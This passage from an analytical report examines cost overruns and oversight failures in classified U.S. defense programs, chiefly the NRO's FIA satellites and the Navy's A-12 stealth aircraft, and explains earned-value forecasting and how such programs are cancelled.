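Senior NRO managers had known much earlier that the program was risky and had decided to accept the risk. The Young panel also found cases across the programs it reviewed in which government and contractor staff recognized problems but did not report them to senior officials. The staff commonly said they thought their superiors did not want to hear about the problems.

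Compartments made it hard to establish afterward who had said what. The inspectors general found that the program office had often kept its slides at a general level of classification when it briefed Congress, the Pentagon and the intelligence director's staff. If briefers discussed a compartmented problem, they did so aloud, so no written record showed whether they had mentioned it or in how much depth. In September 2003 the NRO's director ordered staff to brief at the proper classification level and to document major changes. The agency also agreed to review every program independently, whatever its classification.

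The committees therefore had serious warnings more than three years before the cancellation. They kept funding the program partly because the older satellites would eventually wear out and officials said nothing else could replace them in time. The warnings would have been far more useful before the award, when Congress could still have insisted on a different budget or contract.

### The Young panel's remedy

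The Young panel found that in most national security space programs, cost growth of 50 to 100 percent was already predictable when the government signed the contract. The panel explained this growth using confidence levels. If an estimate has 80 percent confidence, the program has an 80 percent chance of costing no more than that amount. NRO policy was to budget at 50 percent confidence, and the Defense Science Board report put a typical winning bid at about 20 percent.

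The panel gave the example of a program that needs $5 billion at 80 percent confidence:

| Basis of the budget | Confidence | Budget | Growth needed to reach $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's recommendation | 80 percent | $5.00 billion | None |
| NRO policy | 50 percent | $3.75 billion | One third |
| Typical winning bid | 20 percent | $2.50 billion | 100 percent |

A program budgeted from the winning bid would therefore double in cost even if nobody made another mistake. FIA's cost reportedly rose from $6 billion to more than $10 billion, an increase of at least two thirds, which is within the panel's range.

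The panel recommended budgeting at 80 percent confidence and holding 20 to 25 percent of that budget as a reserve. In the example, the reserve would be $1 billion to $1.25 billion, leaving $3.75 billion to $4 billion for planned work, which is close to the 50 percent estimate. Managers could spend the reserve on problems but not on new requirements, a rule that would have protected most of FIA's reserve.

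The panel also wanted officials to treat an unrealistically low bid as a sign that the company did not understand the job. If a bidder offered an excellent telescope design but priced it far too low, the evaluators should lower the bid's technical score. Alternatively, the government could raise the contract's cost to a realistic level without raising the fee.

The report confusingly calls the 80 percent figure the "most probable" cost, although the program will probably cost less than that if the confidence level is right. The panel defended the figure by arguing from experience that surprises in space programs mostly push costs up, so planners cannot expect good and bad luck to cancel out. The history of programs such as FIA supports this argument, but better estimates would deal with the problem more directly.

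The main objection is cost. When Austin's panel repeated the recommendation in 2004, congressional staff replied that applying it to every NRO program would be a tremendous burden. If the estimates were sound, most programs would finish with money to spare, and the agency could again build up balances like those that angered Congress in 1996. As an alternative, Austin suggested holding the extra money centrally at the NRO. That seems the better design if the committees can see the balance and each use of it, because a shared reserve can be smaller.

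Both versions depend on good estimates. According to the NRO, its cost group's estimates typically differed from actual costs by about 15 percent. Austin's panel put the difference at 22 percent for the four major new developments. Stone compared the group's claims of accuracy to hocus-pocus. Even if the total is right, the division between years may be wrong, so a program can run out of money in its third year even though its ten-year budget is large enough.

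### A new contract, then cancellation

The NRO tried to repair FIA before giving up on it. In August 2003 it finished negotiating a restructured contract with Boeing that provided for more testing and risk reduction. The contract put more weight on schedule and making sure the satellites worked, and included a $90 million fee penalty. Boeing could also keep half of any saving up to $200 million. In November the agency told congressional staff that the budget covered all anticipated needs.

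The program now had production problems as well as money problems. A new line of computer chips from Honeywell had so many defective units that deliveries to the program stopped in the late summer of 2002. Poor control of manufacturing then forced Boeing to shut down plants making batteries and power electronics, which delayed work by seven weeks. Subcontractors did more than half of FIA's work, and the NRO blamed much of the continuing trouble on Boeing's inability to direct them.

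In April 2005 the agency told Boeing that its performance over the previous six months would have earned an award score of zero. It suspended Boeing's interim fee payments for a year and put the company on a watch list that barred it from new NRO contracts without special approval. But when the House intelligence committee asked what it would cost to cancel all or part of the program, the NRO's acting director, Dennis Fitzgerald, replied that there was no viable alternative in the near term. He also promised a new review by a "red team" of outside critics, which reported that summer.

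In September 2005 John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, cancelled the optical satellites on the recommendation of Donald Kerr, the NRO's new director. The government moved the optical work back to Lockheed Martin. The cancellation came only months after Fitzgerald's letter, so overseers should test any claim that no alternative exists.

Boeing kept the radar satellites, and four of them, known as Topaz, were in orbit by February 2016. The NRO later praised the company's work on them, according to *NRO Lauds Boeing Performance On Radar Spysat*, a post by the Lexington Institute, a think tank. The low bid and weak supervision applied to both types of satellite, so they cannot fully explain why only the optical ones failed. The difficulty of the optical design probably explains the difference. In November 2003 the NRO still listed fitting the optical payload into the satellite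 as its greatest risk.

### Conflicting figures for the cost

Published cost figures for FIA differ in what they cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon May Slash Boeing Contract* reported in September 2005 that the government had spent more than $10 billion since awarding the contract. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, called FIA a $25 billion program and gave a separate figure for Boeing's development work.

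| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceNews | $6 billion, rising above $10 billion | FIA's original and later estimated cost |
| Los Angeles Times | More than $10 billion | Spending from the 1999 award to September 2005 |
| Center for Public Integrity | $25 billion | The whole satellite program |
| Center for Public Integrity | Nearly $10 billion | The bill for a Boeing development project planned at $5 billion to $7 billion |
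| NRO | $10.49 billion | Total value of the contract under Boeing's August 2003 proposal |
| NRO | $10.34 billion | The 2003 development budget for the satellite contract through fiscal 2009 |

The NRO's yearly figures allow a rough check on the newspaper's. In 2003 the agency budgeted a total of $8.47 billion for development under Boeing's contract through September 30, 2005, the end of that fiscal year. The $10 billion reported in the press may include ground equipment and other government costs, or further overruns after the 2003 plan. None of these figures separates the optical satellites from the radar ones, so the cost of the cancelled part is unknown, and it would be wrong to count the whole $10 billion as lost.

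### What to demand before the award

An overseer has the most influence before the government signs. FIA's history suggests asking for:

- **An independent estimate, compared with the bid part by part.** It should state its confidence level and the money needed each year. If the bid for a telescope is half the estimate, the bidder should explain which labor, materials or tests it can avoid. "Commercial practices" is not a sufficient answer. Since FIA, the NRO's cost group has refused to count savings from such practices without detailed evidence.
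- **A budget based on the estimate.** The overseer should find out how much reserve remains after all known work, who can release it, and whether they can spend it on new requirements.
- **A signed list of requirements, including the compartmented ones.** At least one estimator and one auditor need access to the full list. Any later addition should come with its cost, its effect on the schedule and a source of money.
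- **The contractor's fee at the government's estimate.** This takes a few minutes with the formula above. If the fee has already reached its minimum at that cost, the contract gives the company little reason to control spending.
- **The names and experience of the government's engineers.** They need the authority to inspect the contractor's tests and cost data. The Young panel found that program managers stayed for an average of about two years and recommended at least four.
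- **A fallback with dates and costs.** For FIA, this would have meant keeping the option of buying more of the older satellites until the new ones had passed their main tests.

The NRO adopted several of these checks in response to FIA. Its independent pre-contract assessment now had to examine the program office's staffing, the contract's incentives and the adequacy of planned tests. These changes closely address FIA's failures, but outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials have applied them.

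### The rules now in force

In December 2003 Congress declared that intelligence agencies had a "systemic bias" toward underestimating the cost of major systems, especially in the early stages. The GAO also found unrealistic estimates in openly funded satellite programs. Congress required independent estimates for major intelligence systems and in 2010 added penalties for cost growth.

As of April 2026, section 3097 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code covers intelligence programs that cost more than $500 million, in 2010 dollars, to develop and buy. The Director of National Intelligence must have an independent estimate of a system's full lifetime cost prepared before the President first asks Congress for money to develop or buy it. For an agency inside the Defense Department, such as the NRO, the Director and the Secretary of Defense jointly choose the estimator. They must update the estimate after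 the preliminary design review, after a significant design change, or when circumstances make it inaccurate.

The President must then request the amount in the latest estimate for each year. If he asks for less, he must explain the difference to Congress and describe what would happen to other intelligence programs if the estimate proved right. This rule addresses the NRO's decision to budget from Boeing's price. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires the Director to report whether a new system would raise projected intelligence budgets.

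The ODNI's 2010 directive *Independent Cost Estimates* requires agencies to fund major systems at the level of the endorsed estimate unless ODNI's chief financial officer grants a waiver. It also requires a system for comparing estimates with actual costs. The ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in April 2026, although the office was reviewing its policies.

Once a program is under way, its manager must send the Director a cost report every quarter. Under section 3101 of the U.S. Code, growth is measured against an approved baseline after removing inflation:

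- **At 15 percent growth**, the Director must report the increase and its causes to Congress within 45 days of receiving the cost report.
- **At 25 percent growth**, the Director must terminate the program unless he certifies within 90 days that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative is acceptable, and that its new estimate is reasonable. He must also certify that the program matters more than those that will lose money to it, and that its management can control the cost.

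If the Director does not send the required documents, the agency cannot commit development or procurement money to the program's major contracts. The freeze ends 45 days after Congress receives the documents, whether or not Congress approves. With a baseline of $6 billion, the two thresholds would be $6.9 billion and $7.5 billion, so FIA would have exceeded both.

The law has some gaps. It does not set a confidence level for estimates or require a reserve. Estimators must work from specifications supplied by the program office, so a requirement hidden in a compartment may never reach them. When the Director restructures a program after critical growth, he sets a new baseline, and later growth is measured from there. He can also waive most of the cost-growth rules once the agency has spent 90 percent of the baseline amount, which is when some overruns first become obvious. Between quarterly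 reports, the manager must alert the Director as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that costs have crossed a threshold. At FIA, that alert would have depended on figures from a contractor with good reason to hold to its original bid.

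## Reading cost and schedule data: the A-12 stealth aircraft

A contractor that stands by its original bid must still send the government monthly cost figures, and analysts can often tell from them that the bid was wrong, as several did on the A-12. In March 1990 a Pentagon office read the aircraft's cost reports for the first time and concluded within two days that development would run at least $1 billion over the contract's ceiling price. A month later the Secretary of Defense told Congress that development would finish within the ceiling.

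### The aircraft and its contract

The Navy wanted the A-12 to replace the A-6 Intruder, a carrier-based attack aircraft that had entered service in 1963. Wing cracks had forced the Navy to restrict or ground many A-6s. The Navy also expected to face better air defenses, so it wanted the new aircraft to be stealthy. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Pentagon ordered the A-12 in 1984, wanted it in service by 1994 and ran it as a special access program from the beginning.

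In January 1988 the Navy awarded the A-12 development contract to a team of General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. The companies agreed to build eight aircraft for flight tests and five for ground tests, and to fly the first in June 1990. The fixed-price incentive contract had a target cost of $3.98 billion, a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling price of $4.78 billion, above which the companies would pay all costs.

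Development was a small part of the plan. The Navy intended to buy 858 aircraft for $74.3 billion, according to GAO's *Navy A-12 Cost and Requirements* (1990), and the Air Force was expected to buy 400 of its own version.

### How earned value works

Suppose a contractor has to make ten identical wings, one a month, for $10 million each. After six months it has finished four wings and spent $50 million. It is two wings behind schedule and has spent $10 million more than four wings should have cost. But an overseer who only compares spending with the plan will think the program is $10 million under budget, because the plan called for spending $60 million by then.

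Earned value exposes this by putting a price on the finished work. It needs three figures, all taken at the same date:

| Figure | Meaning | In the wing example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | The budget for the work scheduled by now | $60 million |
| Earned value | The budget for the work finished by now | $40 million |
| Actual cost | What that finished work cost | $50 million |

Two ratios follow from them:

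Cost index = earned value ÷ actual cost = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

Schedule index = earned value ÷ planned value = 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67

Each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of budgeted work, and the contractor has finished two thirds of what it should have. If the other six wings go the same way, the final cost will be:

Forecast = total budget ÷ cost index = 100 ÷ 0.80 = $125 million

The schedule index is harder to use. It measures lateness in dollars of work, so it does not show how many months late the program is. It also returns to 1 as the program finishes, however late it finishes, because earned value and planned value both end up equal to the total budget.

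Christensen (1999), in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*, explains that a contractor divides near-term work into small packages, sometimes more than 100,000 on a large project, and gives each a budget and a date. The contractor plans later work in bigger blocks and breaks them down as the time approaches. The sum of these budgets, spread over time, is the baseline for measuring progress. The Pentagon has used this method since 1967 and checks the contractor's own accounting system against a set of standards. The method still requires judgment, because someone has to decide how much credit to give a half-finished package.

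### The A-12's figures for April 1990

Christensen, an accounting professor, gives the A-12's cumulative figures for April 1990:

| Figure | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Planned value | 2,080 |
| Earned value | 1,491 |
| Actual cost | 1,950 |
| Total budget | 4,046 |
| Contractors' forecast of final cost | 4,400 |

The contractors had finished $589 million less work than scheduled, and that work had cost $459 million more than budgeted. With about 37 percent of the work done, the cost index was 0.76 and the schedule index was 0.72. A simple comparison of spending with the budget would still have looked reassuring, because the program had spent $130 million less than planned.

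Dividing the total budget by the cost index gives a forecast of $5,292 million, about $515 million above the ceiling price and nearly $900 million above the contractors' forecast.

Analysts can also forecast only the remaining work and add it to what the contractor has already spent:

Forecast = actual cost + (total budget − earned value) ÷ performance factor

Using the cost index as the performance factor gives the same $5,292 million. Many analysts also try the schedule index, because a contractor that is behind usually has to pay for overtime or extra staff to catch up. For the A-12, that gives $5,514 million. Multiplying the two indexes gives a lower factor of 0.55 and a forecast of $6,612 million. All three forecasts are well above the ceiling.

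By December 1990 the A-12's cost index had fallen to 0.71, and the Navy's program office forecast a cost of $7.5 billion, assuming that each further dollar would buy only 44 cents' worth of work. The Pentagon's Cost Analysis Improvement Group, which made independent estimates, estimated $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs. Its estimates ranged from $9.5 billion to $17.4 billion, depending on when the aircraft first flew and how much of the spending came afterward. The Navy objected that the cost would reach $10.6 billion only if the contractors' efficiency fell to 31 cents' worth of work per dollar.

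The index forecast came out low because it assumes that the remaining work will resemble the completed work. By April 1990 the A-12's contractors had mostly done design work and made tools. They had not yet assembled or flight-tested an aircraft, and those stages tend to reveal problems that force redesign. At that stage of a program, total budget divided by the cost index is better treated as a minimum for the final cost.

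### Why the work fell behind

The hardest problem was building with advanced composites. The A-12's stealth depended on them, but neither company had enough experience with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). The two companies were also competing on opposing teams to build the Air Force's next fighter, and a Pentagon analyst who studied the program thought they had held back technology that might have helped the A-12.

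The contractors had allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. Engineers released drawings late, which delayed the tools, and without tools the factories could not make parts. Production-quality tooling was due on the assembly floor by September 1989. Beach, the Navy lawyer who later investigated the program, thought that by the summer of 1989 the aircraft probably could no longer make its first flight in June 1990, as planned.

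GAO reported that weight growth alone had added $8 million to the cost of each A-12 between fiscal 1988 and 1989. By January 1991 the design was 8,000 pounds overweight.

None of this was obvious from the program's list of milestones. The Navy paid the contractors 80 percent of their costs every month and held back the rest until they completed an agreed event. GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991) records that six of these events were design and management reviews, for which the Navy paid a total of $1.33 billion. The arrangement gave the companies a strong reason to get each review accepted. GAO's *Events Surrounding the Navy's A-12 Aircraft Program* (1992) reports that the Navy accepted the second phase of the critical design review in December 1989 although the contractors had not finished the work. Beach wrote that the contractors, with the Navy's approval, had "fostered the illusion"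 of passing milestones when they had only postponed the work.

### Warnings in 1989

Navy employees were the first to spot the overrun. In July 1989 a cost analyst at the Naval Air Systems Command noted in a footnote to her monthly summary that a weighted cost index implied a final cost about $200 million over the ceiling. Beach concluded that the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, and his business manager also knew from her work that the forecast based on the cumulative index was the lowest she could justify, and that recent performance was much worse than that index suggested.

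A hypothetical program called Elm shows why recent performance matters. Elm has a total budget of $1,000 million. In its first year it spends $330 million on work budgeted at $300 million, for a cost index of 0.91. Over the next three months it spends $100 million on work budgeted at $60 million. The cumulative index falls to 0.84, which gives a forecast of $1,194 million. If the remaining work goes like the last three months, Elm will cost $1,497 million. The cumulative index changes slowly when performance worsens because it averages recent months with all the earlier ones.

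Elberfeld did not report the analyst's range to his superiors. In his reports of November 1989 and February 1990, he used a lower forecast because he expected the contractors to improve.

In October 1989, the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a budget decision that estimated the A-12 program was $500 million over its ceiling and a year late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the delay as two years. Secretary of the Navy H. Lawrence Garrett and John Betti, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, disagreed with the draft, and the comptroller's office withdrew it before it reached the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

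### From March 26 to June 1, 1990

In December 1989, with the Warsaw Pact collapsing, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. The working group looked at the A-12 in January, received strong assurances from the Navy about cost and schedule, and left further questions for a visit to the contractors in March. Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted more than assurances, so he arranged for Gary Christle, who ran the Pentagon's cost management office, to see the contractors' reports.

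Wayne Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, describes what followed from inside that office, where he was senior analyst. He wrote most of the account as a student paper in the weeks before the cancellation and published it in July 2026, so it is close to the events. It is also loyal to Christle, his supervisor, and admiring of Betti. Abba's dates agree closely with those in the inspector general's review, and together they give this sequence:

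| Date in 1990 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Christle's office gains access. An analyst reads the reports that day and tells Christle the contract is a disaster |
| March 27 | Christle tells Yockey that costs will exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion |
| March 28 | Christle's superior tells Cheney that costs could go a few hundred million dollars over |
| March 29 | Christle briefs Elberfeld |
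| April 4 | Betti hears the $1 billion forecast |
| April 5 | Christle's superior mentions the $1 billion figure to Cheney |
| April 13 | Betti calls the companies. General Dynamics concedes a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it says the contractors can absorb. McDonnell Douglas expects none |
| April 17 | Betti writes to Cheney that the A-12 is the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk |
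| April 26 | Cheney tells Congress that the A-12 will fly by early 1991 and that development will finish within the ceiling |
| May 4 | The contractors tell Elberfeld that they will very likely exceed the ceiling |
| May 31 | The Navy orders six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion |
| June 1 | The contractors announce a further delay, an overrun too large for them to absorb, and specifications they cannot meet |

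Christle estimated a $1 billion overrun by comparing the A-12's figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage, which required no knowledge of stealth or composites. His estimate put the final cost at about $5.8 billion, within the range that the standard formulas give for April.

On April 18 he presented the forecast to Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, who was seeking the Pentagon's agreement to order the first production aircraft. Yockey had asked for the forecast as an example of how earned value works. Cann said he would like to learn more about the technique. The billion dollars did not become an issue at the meeting.

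The companies' assurances to Betti were unreliable. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' bills, later found that McDonnell Douglas had an internal estimate dated April 5, eight days before Betti's call, that put the cost above the ceiling. The inspector general did not try to establish when the companies first knew of the overrun, because criminal investigators were working on that question.

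Bad news also stalled inside the Navy. After the contractors' admission on May 4, Elberfeld called a briefing to alert his superiors. One of them, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly said, "I'm not going to take a problem to [Cann] without a solution". Elberfeld then recommended a candid briefing for Cann, but Calvert told him to cut his points to a two-page paper. The paper was later cut to one page, and Calvert told him not to bring it to the meeting about the production order. Elberfeld attended that meeting but said nothing. According to GAO, his program office was officially forecasting a cost above the ceiling that same month, so the Navy ordered the six aircraft despite its own forecast.

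Congress's information was even more out of date. The Pentagon's regular status report on the A-12 for December 1989 reached Congress on April 25, 1990, and still listed a first flight in June and a purchase of 858 aircraft. Cheney cut the purchase to 620 the next day. The next report, for June, arrived on October 29, after both chambers had passed the defense appropriation and adjourned.

### Two inquiries and the question of blame

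Garrett asked Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's principal deputy general counsel, to find out why the Navy's spring briefings had differed so much from what the contractors admitted in June. On November 28, 1990, Beach reported that the contractors should have disclosed the likely overrun during Cheney's review. Within the Navy, he faulted Elberfeld for playing down the implications of bad data, the commander of the Naval Air Systems Command for weak supervision, and Calvert for failing to inform Cann. Garrett reassigned or retired the three officers. Beach also accepted Elberfeld's claim that he had repeatedly warned his superiors of major challenges, and Garrett kept him on the promotion list for admiral.

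Beach, a Navy lawyer who reported to Garrett, cleared both Garrett and Cann, finding that neither had reason to expect large further overruns. This seems generous, since Cann had seen Christle's forecast on April 18 and Garrett had objected to the comptroller's warning the previous autumn.

The Pentagon's inspector general, Susan Crawford, adopted Beach's recommendations and called his account accurate. She then separately examined how information had moved through the Secretary of Defense's own staff. In her letter of November 29, she found no deliberate suppression there, but concluded that Betti had erred by accepting general assurances from the Navy and the contractors without making them show what was wrong with Christle's figures. Crawford accepted that nobody could realistically have checked Christle's late-March analysis in the few days before Cheney's briefing on April 5, but she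 was less forgiving about the three weeks before Cheney testified. Betti resigned within about two weeks of her letter.

Abba, by contrast, recalls that Beach's team found Betti had acted properly, because Betti had raised serious concerns with the officials responsible and could then rely on their answers. GAO, however, summarized the same investigation as finding both the Navy and the Secretary's office negligent. GAO may have been thinking of Beach's criticism of the aircraft review's working group for not using the comptroller's data.

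Crawford has the better case. Beach's team was poorly placed to judge Betti because he had appointed Christle and two more of his own staff to it. Betti's April 17 note to Cheney passed on the contractors' views but left out his own analyst's forecast, and he had seen a similar warning from the comptroller six months earlier. In his favor, his staff had advised him to delay calling the companies because of sensitive contract talks, and Cheney had heard the $1 billion figure himself. But Cheney's spokesman said the Secretary was constantly told that the problem was under control. Even Abba, who thought Betti the best acquisition chief he had worked under, concluded that Betti's staff had done everything possible and that "any failure was his".

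A smaller flaw in Crawford's reviews was the claim that Christle's analysis had shown the program to be at least a year behind schedule. The Pentagon's research director replied that the analysis had not assessed the schedule at all. The A-12's schedule index showed clearly that the work was late, but calculating the delay in months would have required a separate estimate.

### What secrecy did, and what it did not

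Christle's office routinely checked the cost reports of large contracts and had often found trouble before the services admitted it. It could not check the A-12 because nobody there had access to the reports, even though the Navy program manager sent them every quarter to the Secretary of Defense's staff, who stored them under special access rules. An analyst found the problem on the first day he was allowed to read them.

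Christle's late access to the data also made his warning easier to dismiss. Betti told the inspector general that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Navy officials called the briefing compelling but pointed out that Christle had only recently seen the data. Neither objection would have been possible if his office had followed the contract since 1988.

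Secrecy rules also hindered other reviewers. In January 1990, members of the Cost Analysis Improvement Group visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. They had to hand over their notes before leaving so that the contractor could have them reviewed for classified material and sent on. One set went missing, and the contractor then decided that it had contained nothing classified. Crawford found that the procedure appeared to follow the regulations, but she questioned any rule that gave a contractor control over the notes of the people checking its work. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that program officials abandoned standard reporting and passed information by word of mouth. Aviation Week (1990) reported that both inquiries had cited classification as an obstacle to oversight.

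But secrecy did not distort the figures. Navy teams examined McDonnell Douglas's cost system in December 1989 and General Dynamics's in February 1990, and found that both companies were using them properly. Beach concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problem if officials had used them correctly. These findings call for some caution because the inspector general relied on the Navy's reviews without checking the data, and the audit agency's staff at both plants had skipped required tests of the cost systems. Still, the reports were good enough for the Navy's analyst and Christle to reach the right conclusion.

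Secrecy also did not stop the people with access from acting. The Navy's analyst had the data, but her program manager preferred a lower number. The comptroller's staff knew enough to forecast a $500 million overrun, but senior officials rejected the forecast.

The payment rules also discouraged honest forecasts. Once a forecast passed the ceiling, the government had to reduce its monthly payments so that it did not finance the contractors' loss. Both companies were under pressure to bring in cash, which Beach thought encouraged optimistic forecasts. The audit agency later calculated that the companies had been overpaid by $227 million because they had billed from forecasts that were too low. The Navy said it recovered the money by cutting later payments. GAO's *Key Data Not Routinely Used in Progress Payment Reviews* (1992) found that contracting officers on various other contracts also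 did not routinely use the most timely signs of an overrun.

### Signs to look for

An overseer can run several checks on a contractor's monthly report in a few minutes. The A-12 program failed every check possible with its April 1990 figures.

- Compare the overrun so far with the overrun forecast for the end. The A-12 was already $459 million over, and the contractors forecast a final overrun of $354 million. They were therefore promising to win back $105 million. Christensen calls such recoveries extremely rare, especially after a contract is 20 percent complete.
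- Work out how efficient the contractor would have to become. It had $2,555 million of budgeted work left and, on its own forecast, $2,450 million to spend on it. Each dollar would have to buy $1.04 of work, when each dollar so far had bought 76 cents' worth.
- Divide the total budget by the cost index, and ask the contractor to justify any forecast below the result.
- Calculate the index for the last three or six months as well as for the whole contract. If it is lower, the forecast should probably go up.
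- Be suspicious of a forecast that never changes. On a contract lasting years, it suggests that nobody is revising it.
- Check accepted milestones against the schedule index. If the program is passing its reviews while earned value falls further behind, find out what work the reviewers let the contractor postpone.
- Ask for every forecast, with its date and author. At various times the A-12 had one from the Navy's analyst, one from Elberfeld, one from the comptroller's staff and one inside McDonnell Douglas, and the lower figures were the ones that traveled upward.

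When a contractor cannot finish within its budget, it may ask for a new baseline with a larger budget. This resets the cost and schedule variances to zero, as Coutteau (1992) explains in *What the Department of Defense Non-Major Acquisition Project Manager Should Know About*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. A new baseline can be useful because managers tend to ignore reports based on a plan that nobody can meet. But anyone who sees only the new figures will think the program is healthy, so the overseer should also keep figures measured from the original budget.

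These checks are based on how past contracts turned out, and the evidence for them has limits. Christensen and Templin (2002), in *EAC Evaluation Methods*, tested two common rules on 240 defense contracts: that cost performance gets worse after the 20 percent point, and that the cumulative cost index changes by no more than 0.10 from its value at that point. Among 147 contracts that ended before 1992, the average index fell from 0.996 to 0.951. Among 52 that began after 1991, it fell only from 0.977 to 0.964, a change small enough to be due to chance. Cost performance on development contracts like the A-12's kept getting worse in both periods.

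The index moved by an average of 0.085 on the older contracts and 0.067 on the newer ones, though some contracts moved by more than 0.10. The A-12's index would have had to climb from 0.76 to 0.92 for the program to finish at $4,400 million. An improvement that large was unlikely, though the rule cannot prove it was impossible. An overseer who finds a gap like this should demand an explanation from the contractor before treating the forecast as false.

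### What the inquiries recommended, and what followed

Beach's main recommendation was to make program managers defend their forecasts. A manager would have to justify his estimate of the final cost and rank his five biggest problems, with a best, worst and most likely case for each. His superiors would have to add their own assessments. Beach also wanted a pool of experts from across the Pentagon to carry out special reviews. Abba, whose supervisor drafted the parts on cost, lists several more proposals, including detailed plans for cost oversight before a program could pass a major decision point.

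Many of the reforms were adopted. Yockey, the strongest supporter of earned value among senior officials, succeeded Betti. The audit agency began identifying high-risk contracts for closer checks on payments. A Navy working group made 22 recommendations, including a red, yellow and green warning system based on the cost and schedule indexes. A red rating would go both to the manager's superior and to the official who decided whether the program could proceed, which would have made it harder for an admiral to keep a warning from more senior officials. Coutteau reported in March 1992 that the proposals were still awaiting final approval. The Pentagon also began to require an explanation whenever a contractor's forecast was lower than the one derived from the cost index. That rule would have required an explanation for the A-12 forecast of $4,400 million.

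Abba believes the changes worked, and says the combined overrun on the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts was only 5.5 percent by April 2000. In Christensen and Templin's sample, the average overrun fell from 6.5 percent on contracts completed before 1992 to 4.4 percent on those begun afterward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The recommendation most relevant to secret programs is the hardest to trace. According to Abba, Beach's team asked the Pentagon to resolve any gaps in oversight that security requirements had caused. Crawford separately urged the Secretary of Defense to address the oversight of special access programs. Three months later, her office completed its full review and made no further recommendations, on the grounds that management had dealt soundly with the A-12, which Cheney had cancelled by then. The follow-up work that Abba and Coutteau describe in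 most detail was on training, analysis and reporting. Abba does not say whether cost analysts got standing access to the next secret aircraft, and this remains unclear. The 2009 law that gave the Pentagon's independent cost office access to the department's records would have addressed part of the complaint, but it came almost two decades later.

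## Stopping a program and settling the bill

Cheney ended the A-12 in January 1991, seven months after the contractors admitted they could not absorb the overrun. The government and the contractors then argued for 23 years over who should pay. A secret spy satellite was harder to stop. By 2004 the Senate had voted against it two years in a row, but the program continued until 2007.

### Who can end a program

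Several officials and committees can end a secret program, and each needs different facts to do it well:

| Who | How they can stop it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The program's agency | End the contracts | The cost to finish, the cost to stop and the value of the unfinished work |
| Secretary of Defense | Cancel the program or refuse to rescue a failing contract | An independent estimate, the cause of the trouble and other ways to meet the military need |
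| Director of National Intelligence | Drop it from the national intelligence budget | How it compares with every other way of collecting the same intelligence |
| Authorizing committees | Refuse to approve it | Whether the original need still exists |
| Appropriators | Refuse to fund it | The cost in each year, the unspent balance and the bill for stopping |

The most direct way to stop a program is for the agency running it to cancel the contracts. In 2008 the NRO ended Space Radar, a troubled satellite project, by notifying Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin that it was terminating their contracts, according to Nextgov's *NRO cancels contracts for proposed space radar project* (2008). Support in Congress was already dwindling. An agency may not want to end its own program, so its superiors can take over the decision. *NRO loses decision powers on hush hush program* (2008) reported that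 senior officials had twice that year withheld the NRO's power to decide whether a program could move to its next stage. One of the programs was so secret that the reporter could not name it.

The Nunn-McCurdy law presumes that the Secretary of Defense will end a major weapons program whose unit cost passes a critical threshold. The Secretary must find the cause of the cost growth and estimate the cost of finishing the program as planned or with reduced requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*. But the law does not cover programs that the Secretary designates as highly sensitive and classified.

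Everyone listed in the table needs a reliable estimate of what stopping the program would cost. If a program has $2 billion left to spend and ending its contracts would cost $800 million, cancellation saves only $1.2 billion. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (1991) recommended changing the Pentagon's standard funding report because managers needed more accurate information on these costs.

### The stealth satellite

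On December 8, 2004, John D. Rockefeller IV, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate that he would oppose that year's intelligence authorization because of one "totally unjustified and very wasteful" purchase. He could not say what it was. According to the Congressional Record, he said the Senate had voted for two years to end the program, but the appropriations conference had overruled it. He warned that he might ask for a closed session the next year so that senators could learn the details before voting.

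Ron Wyden, another member of the committee, said adversaries had changed in ways that weakened the original case for the program. He said independent reviews had found that it filled no major gap in intelligence, and independent estimates showed that it would greatly exceed its budget. He also said other systems could do the job at far less cost and risk, and that the committee's votes to cancel the program had been unanimous. Wyden, Rockefeller and two other Democrats, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, refused to sign the House and Senate negotiators' final report on the bill.

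All of that is on the official record, and Rockefeller's office said security officials had approved his statement. But the program's identity comes from the press and outside experts. Three days after the speeches, The Washington Post reported that the NRO was building a new generation of satellites designed to orbit undetected. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that the projected cost had risen from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion, according to the excerpt in *Rocky spysat mystery solved* (2004). The higher figure was a forecast for the whole program, not the amount the government lost.

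Reporters and analysts identified the satellite as the successor to Misty, which the space shuttle Atlantis had carried into orbit in March 1990. Countries that can track a spy satellite know when to hide things from it, and Misty's designers wanted to make tracking much harder. The National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004) includes intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson's account of how the CIA's engineers tested the idea. They relied on another CIA office's argument that Soviet radars and cameras were unlikely to track Misty. Because the program was so tightly compartmented, they did not consult the Naval Research Laboratory, which had experience tracking satellites. Four amateur observers in Europe and Canada then found Misty in orbit. It disappeared from view around November 1990, so the stealth may have partly worked. Still,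 anyone deciding whether to buy a successor needed an independent test of its stealth.

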